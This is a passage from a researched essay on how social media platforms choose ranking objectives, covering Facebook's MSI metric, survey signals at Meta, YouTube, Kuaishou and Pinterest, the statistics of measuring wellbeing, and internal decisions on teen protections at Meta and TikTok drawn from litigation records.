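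Some staff worked on tools meant only for emergencies. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal plan, describes a month-long test of three changes: limiting the speed of reshares, limiting their depth and removing the downstream prediction for shares. The test covered 4% of users in most of the countries Facebook considered most at risk of violence, with a quarter of those users serving as a control group. The plan excluded the United States.

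Trade-offs with engagement may not have been the only obstacle. In *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin argue from the leaked documents that political fears also stopped changes. Facebook denied withholding any change because of its potential effect on one party.

In August 2021, nearly a year and a half after the meeting with Stepanov, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares for political content. Lars Backstrom, the vice president of engineering in charge of ranking, said the company had concluded that for sensitive topics the downsides of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits. By then, user surveys had shown that people wanted less politics, and Facebook had faced months of criticism over the riot at the US Capitol.

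### The angry reaction

In 2017 Facebook began counting each emoji reaction as five likes, and in 2018 it cut this to four. By 2019 its data scientists had found that the "angry" reaction was much more common on toxic posts, low-quality news and health misinformation. Staff proposed giving the reactions different weights, but managers dropped a worldwide change at the last minute. "The voice of caution won out by not trying to distinguish different reaction types," an employee wrote later. An angry reaction still moved a post up the feed, though giving all emotions the same weight may have looked neutral.

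In 2020 Facebook cut all reactions to 1.5 points. That September it set "angry" to zero, raised "love" to 2 and stopped counting single-character comments. Research had found that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their posts. Staff also considered how the change would look, and had asked the communications department whether zero or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable".

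After the change, data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and that their activity was unaffected. Facebook had hesitated for more than a year over a trade-off that turned out not to exist, at least for activity. However, Facebook also changed other weights that month, so the angry reaction's new weight may not explain all of the improvement.

The angry face's importance is also easy to overstate. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that The Washington Post's headline singled out anger when Facebook had raised the weight of all five new reactions. The numbers partly support this objection. People clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, worth about 2 billion points at five points each, compared with 63 billion from likes. The weight could greatly affect a post that drew mostly angry faces, but comments and reshares probably did more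 to shape the feed as a whole.

Demoting bad posts didn't reliably solve the problem either. Facebook could halve the score of a post that its software flagged as harmful, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, while a few posts scored as much as a billion and would stay at the top of the feed even with their scores halved.

### A failed proxy or a growth measure?

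On one reading, Facebook sincerely changed its goal but chose another bad proxy. Backstrom's defence is close to this. He said that any optimization will in some ways get "exploited or taken advantage of". A spokeswoman said that "significant" research had led to MSI, and that Facebook had tested three versions before launch and kept refining the formula in response to feedback. The survey of 69,000 people and the discount for strangers support this reading. So do the video changes of late 2017, which reduced both daily users and the time people spent on Facebook. James Barnes, a former employee who left in 2019, said Facebook had hoped to bring people closer together but didn't understand how the change might backfire.

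The other reading is that MSI was still a growth measure, despite its kinder name. Gizmodo reported that Haugen's lawyers made a similar argument to US financial regulators, alleging that Zuckerberg had misled investors by announcing that Facebook would emphasise meaningful interactions over engagement. The spokeswoman's remark that MSI wasn't a "sea change", because ranking already counted likes, comments and shares, supports their argument.

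Facebook's actions when the two goals conflicted offer some evidence of its motives, though motives are hard to prove. In April 2018 staff found that MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India. According to a November 2019 note, the company could make up the loss by relying less on MSI and recommending more video, the passive use that Zuckerberg had warned about in January 2018. By the end of September 2018 Facebook had identified 11 countries for a mixture of MSI and "appropriate amounts of video". In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that MSI was "no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions" and that ranking public content was a better strategy. Anyone who saw MSI mainly as a wellbeing measure would have had little reason to judge it by the number of visits.

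The view that Facebook was sincere therefore explains the launch fairly well, and the view that it wanted growth better explains what came after. Both can be true, because the people who ran Facebook could have believed in 2018 that comments from friends were good for users and for the company, and then kept only the part of that belief they could check on their dashboards. Nobody outside the company could check whether users benefited. Stray and colleagues described MSI in 2021 as "an explicit proxy for well-being" and noted that Facebook had published no information on outcomes, though it had told the public how many hours of use it had cut.

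### Facebook's goals since

In October 2021 a Facebook spokeswoman still described MSI as a current metric that prioritized conversations between family and friends. The feed now fits that description less well, because Facebook mixes in recommended posts. Its stated goal is to show people what they "find valuable", and a stranger's video can meet that goal as well as a friend's news. On an earnings call in January 2025 Zuckerberg said he was excited to "get back to some OG Facebook", meaning the original version, but he didn't specify what this would look like (Fortune, 2025).

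## Can surveys and other signals replace engagement as the target?

In its 2018 formula, Facebook treated comments as evidence that people found a post meaningful. A more direct method is to ask them. Several large platforms now survey users about individual posts and use the answers in ranking, and in published company tests people rated the resulting feeds somewhat higher. So far, though, platforms have used surveys to adjust engagement ranking rather than replace it, and a company can't learn much about a viewer's life by asking about one video.

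### How a survey changes a feed

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) explains the method for Reels, Facebook's short videos. Each day, Facebook asks viewers in randomly chosen sessions to rate from 1 to 5 how well the video they just saw matches their interests. Engineers convert each answer to a yes or no and train a small model to predict it, using inputs that include the main system's existing predictions of what the viewer will do. The small model can then estimate an answer for any user and any video, including the vast majority of pairings that Facebook never asked about. The estimate becomes one more term in the value model, raising some videos modestly and lowering others.

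Suppose people who finish celebrity clips usually say the clips don't match their interests, while people who finish woodworking videos say they do. The model will then treat watch time as stronger evidence of interest for woodworking videos than for celebrity clips. It still has to infer a viewer's opinion of a new video from what similar behaviour has meant before.

Meta previously used a rule of thumb to guess people's interests. When the rule indicated a match, the viewer agreed 48.3% of the time. The survey model raised this to 63.2%, but more than a third of its positive predictions are still wrong.

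Survey answers are scarce. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of views, and that fewer than 2% of those questionnaires get a click. A million views therefore produce at most about 100 answers, alongside a million records of watch time. If engineers trained one model on both together, the watch-time data would outweigh the answers. Kuaishou instead trains a separate part of the model on the survey, then uses a further training step to move the main ranking towards the order that people's answers imply.

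People who answer surveys also differ from people who don't. Suppose half of an app's users are heavy users and half are light users, but heavy users supply 80% of the survey answers. If 80% of heavy users and 40% of light users are satisfied, the raw survey will show 72% satisfaction when the true figure is 60%. Analysts can correct this by giving each light user's answer four times the weight. The correction fails if the light users who answer are happier than those who don't, a difference the company's records may not show. Timing can add another bias. Kuaishou surveys people only after they have watched seven seconds or half of the video, so it misses those who disliked the video and swiped away after three seconds.

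The predictions are also noisy. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation. Several platforms found that the same model's accuracy varied between subjects, such as cats and politics.

*You Know What You Will Like* (2026), which uses data from the non-commercial film recommender MovieLens, finds that people predict their own ratings better than recommender systems do. Platforms could draw on what users know about their own tastes by letting them set preferences, but on most platforms only a few percent of users touch the ranking controls. Defaults matter much more. Meta found that 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to opt in, whereas 35% left them hidden when hiding was the default.

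### Choosing the question

Small changes in wording can alter survey answers a lot. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop had often seen answers differ widely depending on whether the question was if a post makes you angry or if it would make people angry. Companies can also pick a question for the result it gives. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its measures of misinformation. Facebook could then demote misinformation on the grounds that users disliked it.

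Meta staff have been open about choosing a survey question because it predicts retention. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, compared three questions in a video feed across 18 countries. Two familiar questions asked whether a video was worth the viewer's time and whether it matched their interests. The third asked how likely viewers were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Each question received between 58,000 and 77,000 answers.

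The researchers then tried to predict who would come back the next day. A model using people's past behaviour and background was right 78% of the time. Adding answers to the new question raised this to 83%, while adding "worth your time" left it at 78%.

The new question has an obvious advantage because it asks people to forecast what the model is predicting. The more interesting result is that, once the model had the behavioural data, adding people's answers to "worth your time" didn't improve its predictions of whether they would return. A team that wants retention might therefore drop that question, but the same result is a reason not to treat retention as proof that people value what they watch. Someone who can't stop opening the app could honestly answer "very likely" to the new question. Bakhshi and colleagues warn that their results cover next-day returns and a 14-day test, and don't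 establish longer-run value to users.

All three questions are also about a single video. Someone could rate forty three-minute videos in a row as worth their time and still regret the two hours. Some platforms get closer to measuring that regret by asking people about their previous visit when they next open the app. The dating app Hinge has a feature called "We Met" that asks users about something outside the app, how their dates went. The Knight-Georgetown Institute recommends this feature as a model, though a video feed rarely has an outcome as clear as a date.

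### YouTube's successive targets

YouTube initially relied on clicks, which rewarded misleading thumbnails even if viewers left within seconds. Adding watch time in 2012 weakened that incentive but did nothing about videos that people finished and wished they hadn't started. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive, has presented the change as a success because it raised retention. But YouTube's 2018 presentation on digital wellbeing, which emerged in the school districts' lawsuit, described the product as still serving engagement at the expense of what users had meant to do.

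YouTube next added surveys. By 2019, according to a paper that Cunningham and colleagues cite, it was using a neural network to predict survey answers and counting the predictions in its ranking. One version of the survey offered the choices "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". Several workshop participants mentioned that people rarely choose anything but 4 or 5 on an ordinary five-point scale, and the lopsided choices are a response to that problem.

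YouTube also demoted videos that it considered trashy or sensational. Three weeks later people were watching 0.5% less, but by the three-month mark they were watching more than a comparison group. A team that had to decide after two weeks would probably have dropped the change.

The company reported both results in its own account of its successes. They show that a better proxy can benefit the business, but neither is a measure of wellbeing.

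### Pinterest and X

Pinterest has made its use of signals other than engagement part of its public identity. Its chief executive, Bill Ready, quoted in Social Media Today, compares engagement ranking to a car crash. He says people can't look away, but the vast majority will say no if you ask whether they want to see another. The company surveys its users and lets them choose which body types, hair patterns or skin tones to see first.

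According to Pinterest's *A better internet is possible*, the company's algorithm also prioritises deliberate actions such as saving an idea. A save is still engagement under Cunningham and colleagues' definition, though it takes more thought than pausing over a picture. Pinterest has therefore changed which behaviour counts most and added information that doesn't come from behaviour.

Ready also turned off social features for users under 16. Fortune (2025) links that decision to a 26% fall in Pinterest's share price, and reports that Gen Z later grew to over 40% of Pinterest's users. This is encouraging, but one company's growth can't show which decision caused it. Pinterest may also have an easier task than its rivals. Social Media Today points out that a service focused on shopping can more easily give up some engagement than X, which depends on real-time news.

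Elon Musk set a more ambitious target after buying Twitter, now X, in 2022. He wanted the company to increase "unregretted" user time, which would exclude time people wished they had spent differently. Measuring this would have required asking people what they regretted.

In January 2024, Musk was celebrating total time instead. Robison (2024), in *Elon Musk's new ‘user seconds’ metric*, reported that he had posted a graph with a seven-day average of 360.7 billion user-seconds, or about 100 million hours. This total includes regretted hours and gives them the same weight as any others.

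X's published code contains no sign of the target either. In January 2026, X replaced its hand-written ranking rules with a system built on the Grok language model, according to PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets*. The May 2026 version predicts 15 actions, all of them things people do to posts or their authors. The penalty for posts that a user is likely to reject comes closest to capturing regret, but someone can regret an hour on X without disliking any post. X may still survey people privately, since the code doesn't show what staff measure or aim for.

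A Stanford-led study suggests that the gap remains. *Your For You algorithm disagrees with you*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that as the feed gets better at reading users' behaviour, it moves further from what they care about.

### What platform staff agree on

Cunningham and colleagues' 2024 paper, which Pinterest and LinkedIn employees helped write, is the fullest public account of what platforms have learned about these signals. It grew out of a workshop where 18 people spent eight hours debating 20 propositions. Their discussion was off the record, so the paper pairs each proposition with whatever evidence is public, much of it from Frances Haugen's leak. Experiments support some of the propositions, while others depend mainly on what participants had seen at work.

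| Claim | Main support in 2024 |
|---|---|
| People spend more time on an engagement-ranked feed than on a chronological one | Experiments: time fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months of a mostly chronological feed |
| Quality signals can cost engagement at first and raise it later | Experiments at Facebook and YouTube |
| Many types of quality signal raise retention | Mostly professional judgement |
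| Ranking by predicted survey answers helps retention | Professional judgement, with no clear public evidence |
| Deliberate actions matter more for retention than casual ones | Mostly professional judgement |
| Ranking changes usually move wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations (SD) | Experiments |

A quality signal is a score for a post that is the same for every viewer, such as an estimate of whether the post is clickbait. Facebook tested these scores by giving a random group of users a feed that used fewer of them. After a month, this group was seeing about 0.4% more posts than other users. After two years, it was less active than they were. The penalties for clickbait and for sites stuffed with ads therefore reduced engagement somewhat at first but kept people more active in the long run.

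This is good evidence for the pattern, but it covers a narrow range of content. Clickbait annoys people soon after they click on it, so removing it would plausibly bring them back eventually. The same may not be true of a feed that people find pleasant and hard to leave. The workshop participants believed that many other quality scores also raise retention, and they were in a position to know, but outsiders can't check this.

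Even a good long-run result can be hard to persuade colleagues with. Ravi Iyer, a co-author who spent about four and a half years at Meta, discussed the Facebook test with Hendrix (2024) in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*. He said it is hard to convince someone that something "bad for their current metrics will be good in two years". His co-author Jonathan Stray added that smaller or newer platforms often can't run such long tests and don't know the benefit exists, because companies keep their results secret.

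Facebook also tested a simple form of negative feedback. It used clicks on the small X in the corner of each post to predict which posts people would dislike, and included the prediction in its ranking. "Worth your time" answers improved by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral content fell by 8 to 10%. Clicking an X takes much less effort than answering a survey, so Facebook gets more clicks than survey answers.

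Policymakers often favour chronological feeds as the alternative. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) calls the choice between these and today's default feeds a false one. In the 2020 election experiments, a mostly chronological feed raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources on Facebook by 70% compared with the usual feed. The usual feed already included quality penalties, so the result is evidence that engagement ranking with such penalties works better than no ranking, but it is little evidence about engagement ranking alone.

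### Ranking experiments since 2025

Since 2024, companies have published some of the missing evidence on surveys, and academics have found a way to test new rankings without a company's permission. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025) recruited 1,256 people on X for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Their software reordered each person's feed in the browser, using a language model to spot posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. Showing people fewer of these posts made them feel about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale.

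In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used the same approach for six months on Facebook, Reddit and X. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. One alternative added news from credible sources, and another promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones. The table compares the study's pooled results with those of three company tests of survey-based ranking.

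| Test | Scale | What users reported | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 5.1% of traffic in two parts of an app, 7 days | "Satisfied" answers up 0.9% and 0.5% | Watch time up 0.6% and 0.5% |
| Meta, on Reels | Over 10 million users | High ratings up 5.4%, low ratings down 6.8% | Total engagement up 5.2% |
| Bakhshi and colleagues | 14 days | "Not interested" feedback down 2.6% | Visits per user up 0.03% |
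| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 people, six months | Experiences worse by 0.04 SD, no change in wellbeing | Minutes a day down 0.37 on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, up 0.32 on X |

In all three company tests, people gave better feedback and used the product more. This shows that survey signals can improve a feed without reducing engagement, at least for a week or two, but not how often that happens. If a survey term raised satisfaction and cut watch time by 2%, it would probably fail its launch review, and the company would have little reason to write a paper about it. The tests also don't show whether the feed became more satisfying or just harder to stop watching, because the questions were about single videos and the other measures tracked behaviour.

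The academics had no product to protect, and their results are more mixed. The alternative feeds reduced hostility between parties by 0.03 standard deviations and increased time on X, so X's own ranking evidently wasn't the best even for engagement. But people reported slightly worse experiences, and the feeds had no detectable effect on wellbeing after six months. The software worked only on desktop computers, and people do most of their scrolling on phones, so a change to the whole service might have larger effects.

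### Can a team "optimize wellbeing"?

Suppose a manager ignores all these proxies and tells a team to optimize wellbeing itself. The team would have to see within a two-week A/B test whether a change had helped, and for most changes it couldn't. The number of survey answers it needs in each group is roughly

answers per group ≈ 16 / *d*²

where *d* is the size of the effect in SD. This gives the team an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% threshold.

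In the large election trial, leaving Facebook for six weeks improved people's emotional state by 0.06 SD. If one ranking change has a tenth of that effect (*d* = 0.006), the team needs about 440,000 survey answers per group to detect it. At a 2% response rate, it would have to send the survey to 22 million people per group for each change it tests.

Companies have also had difficulty measuring effects on wellbeing in practice. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its 2018 ranking change, comparing them with a group that had gone six months without it, and found no difference in general wellbeing. If the groups were equal in size, the survey could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 0.02 standard deviations. Instagram found that hiding like counts reduced negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on broad wellbeing measures. An internal Facebook document described even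 the measures of sentiment towards the company as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

Two weeks may also be too soon to judge a ranking change. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that people take about three months to adjust to one. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building A News Recommender* (2025) reports that there is little or no published research on how long such a change takes to affect users' experience.

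So teams can't yet use wellbeing as the target for routine launches. Using it as a guardrail is easier, because the measure only has to catch harm large enough to be worth stopping. To detect a fall of 0.05 SD, a team needs about 6,400 answers per group, or 320,000 people surveyed at the same response rate. A large platform can manage that for its bigger changes. Goodhart's law is also less of a threat, because teams aren't trying to maximize the measure.

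The six-month experiment suggests how this could work. Adding news reduced hostility between parties by 0.044 SD but worsened people's reported experiences by 0.068 SD. Promoting constructive posts while demoting toxic ones reduced hostility by almost as much, 0.042 SD, without a significant decline in reported experiences. A team using reported experiences as a guardrail would have had to rework the first version.

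If the rule blocks a change only when the survey proves harm, a team can pass by surveying too few people to detect it. A stricter rule would require enough responses to rule out a fall in the survey score beyond the limit.

Averages can also hide harm. If a change lowers wellbeing by 0.06 SD for one user in ten and doesn't affect anyone else, the average falls by only 0.006 SD. Detecting the change takes 440,000 answers per group in the whole population, but only about 4,400 among the affected users. The team has to know in advance which users to study, such as teenagers or people who use the app late at night. Narrower questions help as well. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that "a narrow scope works". The paper's example is reducing unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers, which is much easier than raising their general wellbeing.

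Small losses can still accumulate. Ten launches that each lowered wellbeing by 0.006 SD would together cancel a gain as large as the one from leaving Facebook, yet each would fall well below a limit of 0.05 SD. A holdout group would show the total loss. Platforms already keep such groups to measure growth, so they could start by asking the people in them about their wellbeing.

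## Where inside a company do proposals to change the objective stop?

A wellbeing guardrail protects users only if somebody with authority adopts it and accepts that it will block some launches. Employees at Meta and TikTok have proposed more modest changes, such as hiding like counts or making teenagers' accounts private. Some proposals stopped because the company wouldn't collect the evidence. Others stopped because the team behind them had no say over launches, because they did badly in an A/B test, or because executives thought they would drive away too many users. A few launched years later, often in a weaker form.

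Much of the record comes from *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment*, the school districts' one-sided brief. Meta told Scripps News that the full record would show it had "made real changes to protect teens", including Teen Accounts with built-in protections.

### Evidence that companies avoid collecting

In June 2018, shortly before the app Musical.ly became TikTok, a member of the rebranding team wanted to use a survey to learn users' ages by asking what level of school they attended. A co-founder of Musical.ly objected that offering "elementary school" as an answer would be "definitely violating COPPA", the US law that requires parents' consent before a service collects data from children under 13, and worried that the Federal Trade Commission might ask for the results. Another executive noted that the company's position with regulators was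 that it didn't collect such information. The age questions were removed from the survey.

The legal risk was real, but the decision also fits what Lenhart and Owens call strategic ignorance. Without age data, staff couldn't show how many children a change would help. Safety staff at Meta had the same problem. Leadership there decided in 2020 not to build software to detect users under 13. According to an internal message from that year, Mosseri also opposed asking existing Instagram users for their age because he considered it intrusive.

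Research can also end partway, as Project Mercury did after its pilot, or fail to reach anyone who could act on it. The intern who estimated in 2017 how many people were addicted to Facebook emailed Mosseri, then head of News Feed, to ask for a meeting. Mosseri later testified that he "can't meet with every intern that reaches out". Most executives would say the same, so a junior employee needs someone more senior to take a finding further.

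### Staff who can advise but not decide

In April 2019 a senior executive emailed Zuckerberg the company's figures on problematic use and asked for 24 more people to work on wellbeing. Mosseri, who by then ran Instagram, replied, "I don't see us funding this from Instagram any time soon," and the team had to manage with its existing staff. In August 2021 Nick Clegg told Zuckerberg that wellbeing work was understaffed and scattered across teams, and in November he followed up with a smaller request. According to the districts' lawyers, Zuckerberg answered neither message and the extra staff never came.

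A refused request for staff proves little by itself, because every team wants more people. When Instagram's co-founder Kevin Systrom asked for safety engineers in 2017, Zuckerberg said he supported the projects but that Facebook had "more extreme issues" at the time.

Even a team with enough people could lack the power to launch anything. Instagram staff worked on software to detect posts likely to make people feel worse about their looks, so that the app could stop recommending them to teenagers at risk. A former employee testified that the team believed it had a solution but that Mosseri did not approve it. A data scientist and a data engineer on the project then quit. The lawyers don't give Mosseri's reasons.

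At TikTok, product staff could bypass the Trust and Safety team. In 2023 they tested effects that automatically retouched users' faces, including those of minors, without consulting the team. A witness confirmed that product changes didn't routinely go through a safety review.

Academic studies of ethics staff, which were not written to support a lawsuit, describe similar difficulties. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed people responsible for ethics at Silicon Valley companies. These employees had to work within their industry's usual assumptions, including that a company can do only what the market allows. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These workers' colleagues cared most about the next launch, and managers rewarded progress on metrics,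 which rarely exist for ethics work. Frequent reorganizations also broke up the working relationships that the ethics workers depended on.

The last of these problems, reorganization, is easy to overlook because it can happen without anyone rejecting a proposal. According to a Meta document on problematic use, the company stopped funding such work at the end of 2019. Joshua Simons, a researcher on Facebook's Responsible AI team, testified that the company disbanded it. Anyone who took up the same problem later had to find new allies and new evidence.

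### When the test shows a loss

In 2020 Facebook tried to demote posts that users would consider "bad for the world". Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) report in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* that the company's surveys had found such posts were more common among those with a wide reach. A team trained a model to predict which posts people would object to and moved those posts down the feed. People saw fewer objectionable posts but opened Facebook less often. An internal summary reads, "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds but didn't reduce sessions, and Facebook approved it.

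The size of the original drop isn't public, so outsiders can't judge whether the first version reduced sessions too much to be acceptable. The drop might also have been temporary, like the early loss in Facebook's two-year test of clickbait penalties. To find out, someone would have had to defend lower session numbers at every review.

Instagram's plan to hide like counts, Project Daisy, had better support than most proposals. Mosseri announced the US test publicly in 2019, and researchers found that hiding the counts made people compare their likes with others' less often. But in the tests, advertising revenue also fell by 1% and time spent by 0.29%. Zuckerberg wrote that there was "something nice about not quantifying" likes, but he was "unconvinced" that a full rollout would be positive. Meta shelved the plan, then brought it back in 2021 as an optional setting.

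One employee concluded that if Daisy couldn't launch, even with so much research and publicity behind it, probably no broad change for wellbeing could. Another complained that the company had set the bar for such changes "too high to be achievable". The measured benefit was small, though. A manager can look up what 1% of revenue is worth but has to use judgement to value a 2% fall in social comparison, and a sceptic can always ask for another study.

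Some proposals never reached a test. In 2021 an Instagram team was developing Take a Break, a reminder to stop after 20 minutes, and wanted to test switching it on by default for new teenage users. Leadership didn't allow the test because it considered this a "one-way door": removing a safety feature after launch would look bad. The team had also agreed to disregard any version that materially damaged growth, engagement or revenue.

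Meta launched Take a Break as an optional feature, although the company had predicted that over 99% of teenagers wouldn't use it. It then announced that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminder kept it on. This can be true even if, as the districts' lawyers say, only 0.45% of users adopted the feature.

### TikTok's 60-minute limit

TikTok introduced a default limit of 60 minutes a day for minors in March 2023. Its Trust and Safety team had proposed a "hard cap", but the government relations team preferred a limit that teenagers could turn off. Users who reached the limit could continue by entering a four-digit code.

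According to Kentucky's complaint, as reported in ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, TikTok judged the feature by three metrics, including "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". None of the three was a reduction in teenagers' screen time. TikTok had planned to "revisit the design" if use fell by more than 10%. In a test, average use fell about 1.4%, from 108.5 minutes a day to 107.

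A fall of 10% would have left average use at about 98 minutes. If every teenager had kept to the 60-minute limit, average use would have fallen by at least 45%, and TikTok's rule would have required a redesign of the feature. An internal report on a related screen-time tool for minors listed "stay duration", the time people spend in the app, as a guardrail metric.

*States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) quotes a TikTok project manager as saying, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." Another employee said the aim was to contribute to daily active users and retention. TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, replied that the company had launched its default time limits voluntarily.

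TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had the technical means to limit children's use of the app. Since 2021, Douyin, its Chinese version of TikTok, has limited verified users under 14 to 40 minutes a day and locked them out from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Such a cap needs reliable age checks, which TikTok didn't have in the US, but a company witness confirmed that nothing prevented ByteDance from launching TikTok with the same protections.

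### Does a dropped goal still count?

People are less likely to support a proposal that lowers a metric if their targets depend on it. *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) is based on interviews with people working on responsible AI in industry. The interviewees often found that performance reviews gave them little credit for this work, so employees who wanted to advance were better off spending their time on something else. The court records contain much more about teams' goals than about individual reviews.

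Meta used to set goals for time spent. In early 2014 it aimed to increase time spent by 5% over the first half of the year, and Zuckerberg wrote that this was the goal that concerned him most. In his deposition he confirmed that a 2016 document included a goal of increasing time spent by 12%. Instagram's goals for the second half of 2017 included 28 minutes of use. According to a Facebook document from the first half of 2019, time per person was "ahead of H1 goal".

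Zuckerberg answered questions about these goals on 18 February 2026 in Los Angeles, where a young woman was suing Meta and YouTube. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, reminded him that he had told Congress he didn't give Instagram's team goals for increasing the time people spend. According to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026), Zuckerberg said that Meta had such goals "earlier on in the company", but that he later decided teams shouldn't have them and should focus on "utility and value instead".

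Lanier also showed the jury later "milestones", in which daily use of Instagram rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 in 2026. The plaintiffs' brief includes the same figures, along with a forecast that daily users would grow from 1.5 billion to 1.95 billion. Together these imply that total use would rise from 60 billion minutes a day to about 90 billion. The districts' lawyers call the figures targets, while Zuckerberg denied that such benchmarks reflected an effort to maximize scrolling. A company might need such projections just to plan its servers and ad sales.

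Zuckerberg described time spent as a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable, assuming that "if something is valuable, then people will do it more". Lanier asked whether addiction might also make people do something more. Zuckerberg answered, "I'm not sure what to say to that" (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more*). He allowed that it could be true but didn't think it applied here.

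His assumption is plausible, but Kleinberg and colleagues' model shows how people can use something more and benefit less from it. Lanier's question applies at least to the users whose problematic use Zuckerberg had acknowledged in his deposition.

Time spent can keep rising after a company stops treating it as a goal if the company still uses it to decide launches. Suppose a team with no goal to raise time spent develops ten changes in half a year. Five would each raise time spent by 0.3%, and the other five would each lower it by 0.3%. If all ten launch, time spent stays about the same. If a guardrail blocks every change that lowers time spent by more than 0.1%, only the first five launch, and time spent rises by 1.5%.

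Meta's handling of Daisy and Take a Break suggests that time spent still had this kind of influence after 2019. In the second half of 2023, Facebook measured business value with a metric called "revenue weighted time spent", and Meta's own expert witness accepted that this seemed to be the case. Meta also kept goals for user numbers. The US District Court for the Northern District of California cites an email in which Meta's chief financial officer asked for updates on goals for teenagers, including a goal of reaching millions of them. Zuckerberg may well have removed the formal goal for time spent, but a team whose product reduced it could still be stopped from launching.

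Launches that went ahead even though they reduced time spent would be better evidence of a change in the objective. Facebook went ahead with one in late 2017, when it showed people fewer viral videos.

### Private accounts for teenagers

The best-documented dispute was about whether to make teenagers' Instagram accounts private by default to make it harder for strangers to contact them. In 2019 a Meta researcher interviewed Instagram users in Los Angeles, and almost all of them thought younger and new users should start with private accounts. The researcher recommended private defaults for all teenagers. When Meta asked its growth team what effect the change would have, one reply was that it would "likely smash engagement".

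By spring 2020 the growth team had estimated a loss of 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year. In April, leadership told the wellbeing researchers that it would not create new default settings. According to the districts' lawyers, it also asked them to "give us a story that frames our decision that we've already made". Two researchers then wrote a note arguing that tighter defaults would keep new users from forming good connections with people they didn't know. One of them got a promotion a month later. The lawyers imply a connection but don't show that the note led to the promotion.

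The proposal came back in August 2020 with much wider support. The policy, legal, communications, privacy and wellbeing teams all recommended launching. Only the growth team opposed it, forecasting that the change would leave Instagram with 2.2% fewer daily teenage users after five years. Meta did not launch the change that year. Engineers had told Yan and colleagues that a "no" from the legal team is final, but lawyers evidently had less power to get a new protection launched than to block something.

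An internal estimate put the benefit at 5.4 million fewer unwanted interactions a day in direct messages. The districts' lawyers multiply this by 365 and blame the delay for 1.9 billion unwanted interactions between adults and minors. They assume the daily number would have stayed the same all year. The quoted estimate also doesn't include a count of messages from adults, though even a small fraction of 5.4 million would be a large number.

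Executives had no common unit for comparing unwanted messages with lost users. They had a five-year forecast of the loss, but the brief cites no forecast of how many teenagers might stay longer on a safer app. Mosseri testified in February 2026 that profitable decisions are "not good for the company, over the long run" if they are bad for people's wellbeing. A company that believed this would want both forecasts before deciding.

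In 2021 Instagram began showing new users under 16 a screen that asked whether they wanted a public or private account, with private already selected. Instagram's former head of safety and wellbeing, Vaishnavi Jayakumar, testified that Meta chose this over making accounts private automatically because it was concerned about growth. Meta also announced a block on messages from unknown adults, but the block had gaps. During an internal emergency in February 2022, staff found that half of the message requests to teenagers still came from adults. Meta extended private accounts to all teenagers, including existing users, by the end of 2024.

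### What eventually launched

Other proposals stalled for even longer. One of Facebook's first engineers suggested parental supervision in 2009, and Chris Cox, now Meta's chief product officer, replied that it seemed more "nice to have" than important. The table lists this and four later proposals, with usage figures from the plaintiffs' brief.

| Proposal | First raised | Launched | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
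| Parental supervision on Facebook | 2009 | 2023 | 0.15% of young users |
| Quiet Mode, which limits Instagram notifications | 2017 | 2023, as an option | 0.26% of users |
| Hidden like counts on Instagram | 2019 | 2021, as an option | 3.48% of young users |
| Take a Break on Instagram | 2021 | 2021, as an option | 0.45% of users |
| Private accounts for all teenagers on Instagram | 2019 | 2024 | On by default |

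Making a feature optional helps it through a launch review because few people will use it. Meta predicted that the optional version of Take a Break would have no impact on revenue or time spent on Instagram. Making it optional removed most of the benefit along with most of the effect on revenue and time spent. People who have trouble putting the app down are poorly placed to look for the right menu, and Meta's researchers already knew that most users never do. A product team may still see the optional version as a fair compromise because it lets people who want help have it.

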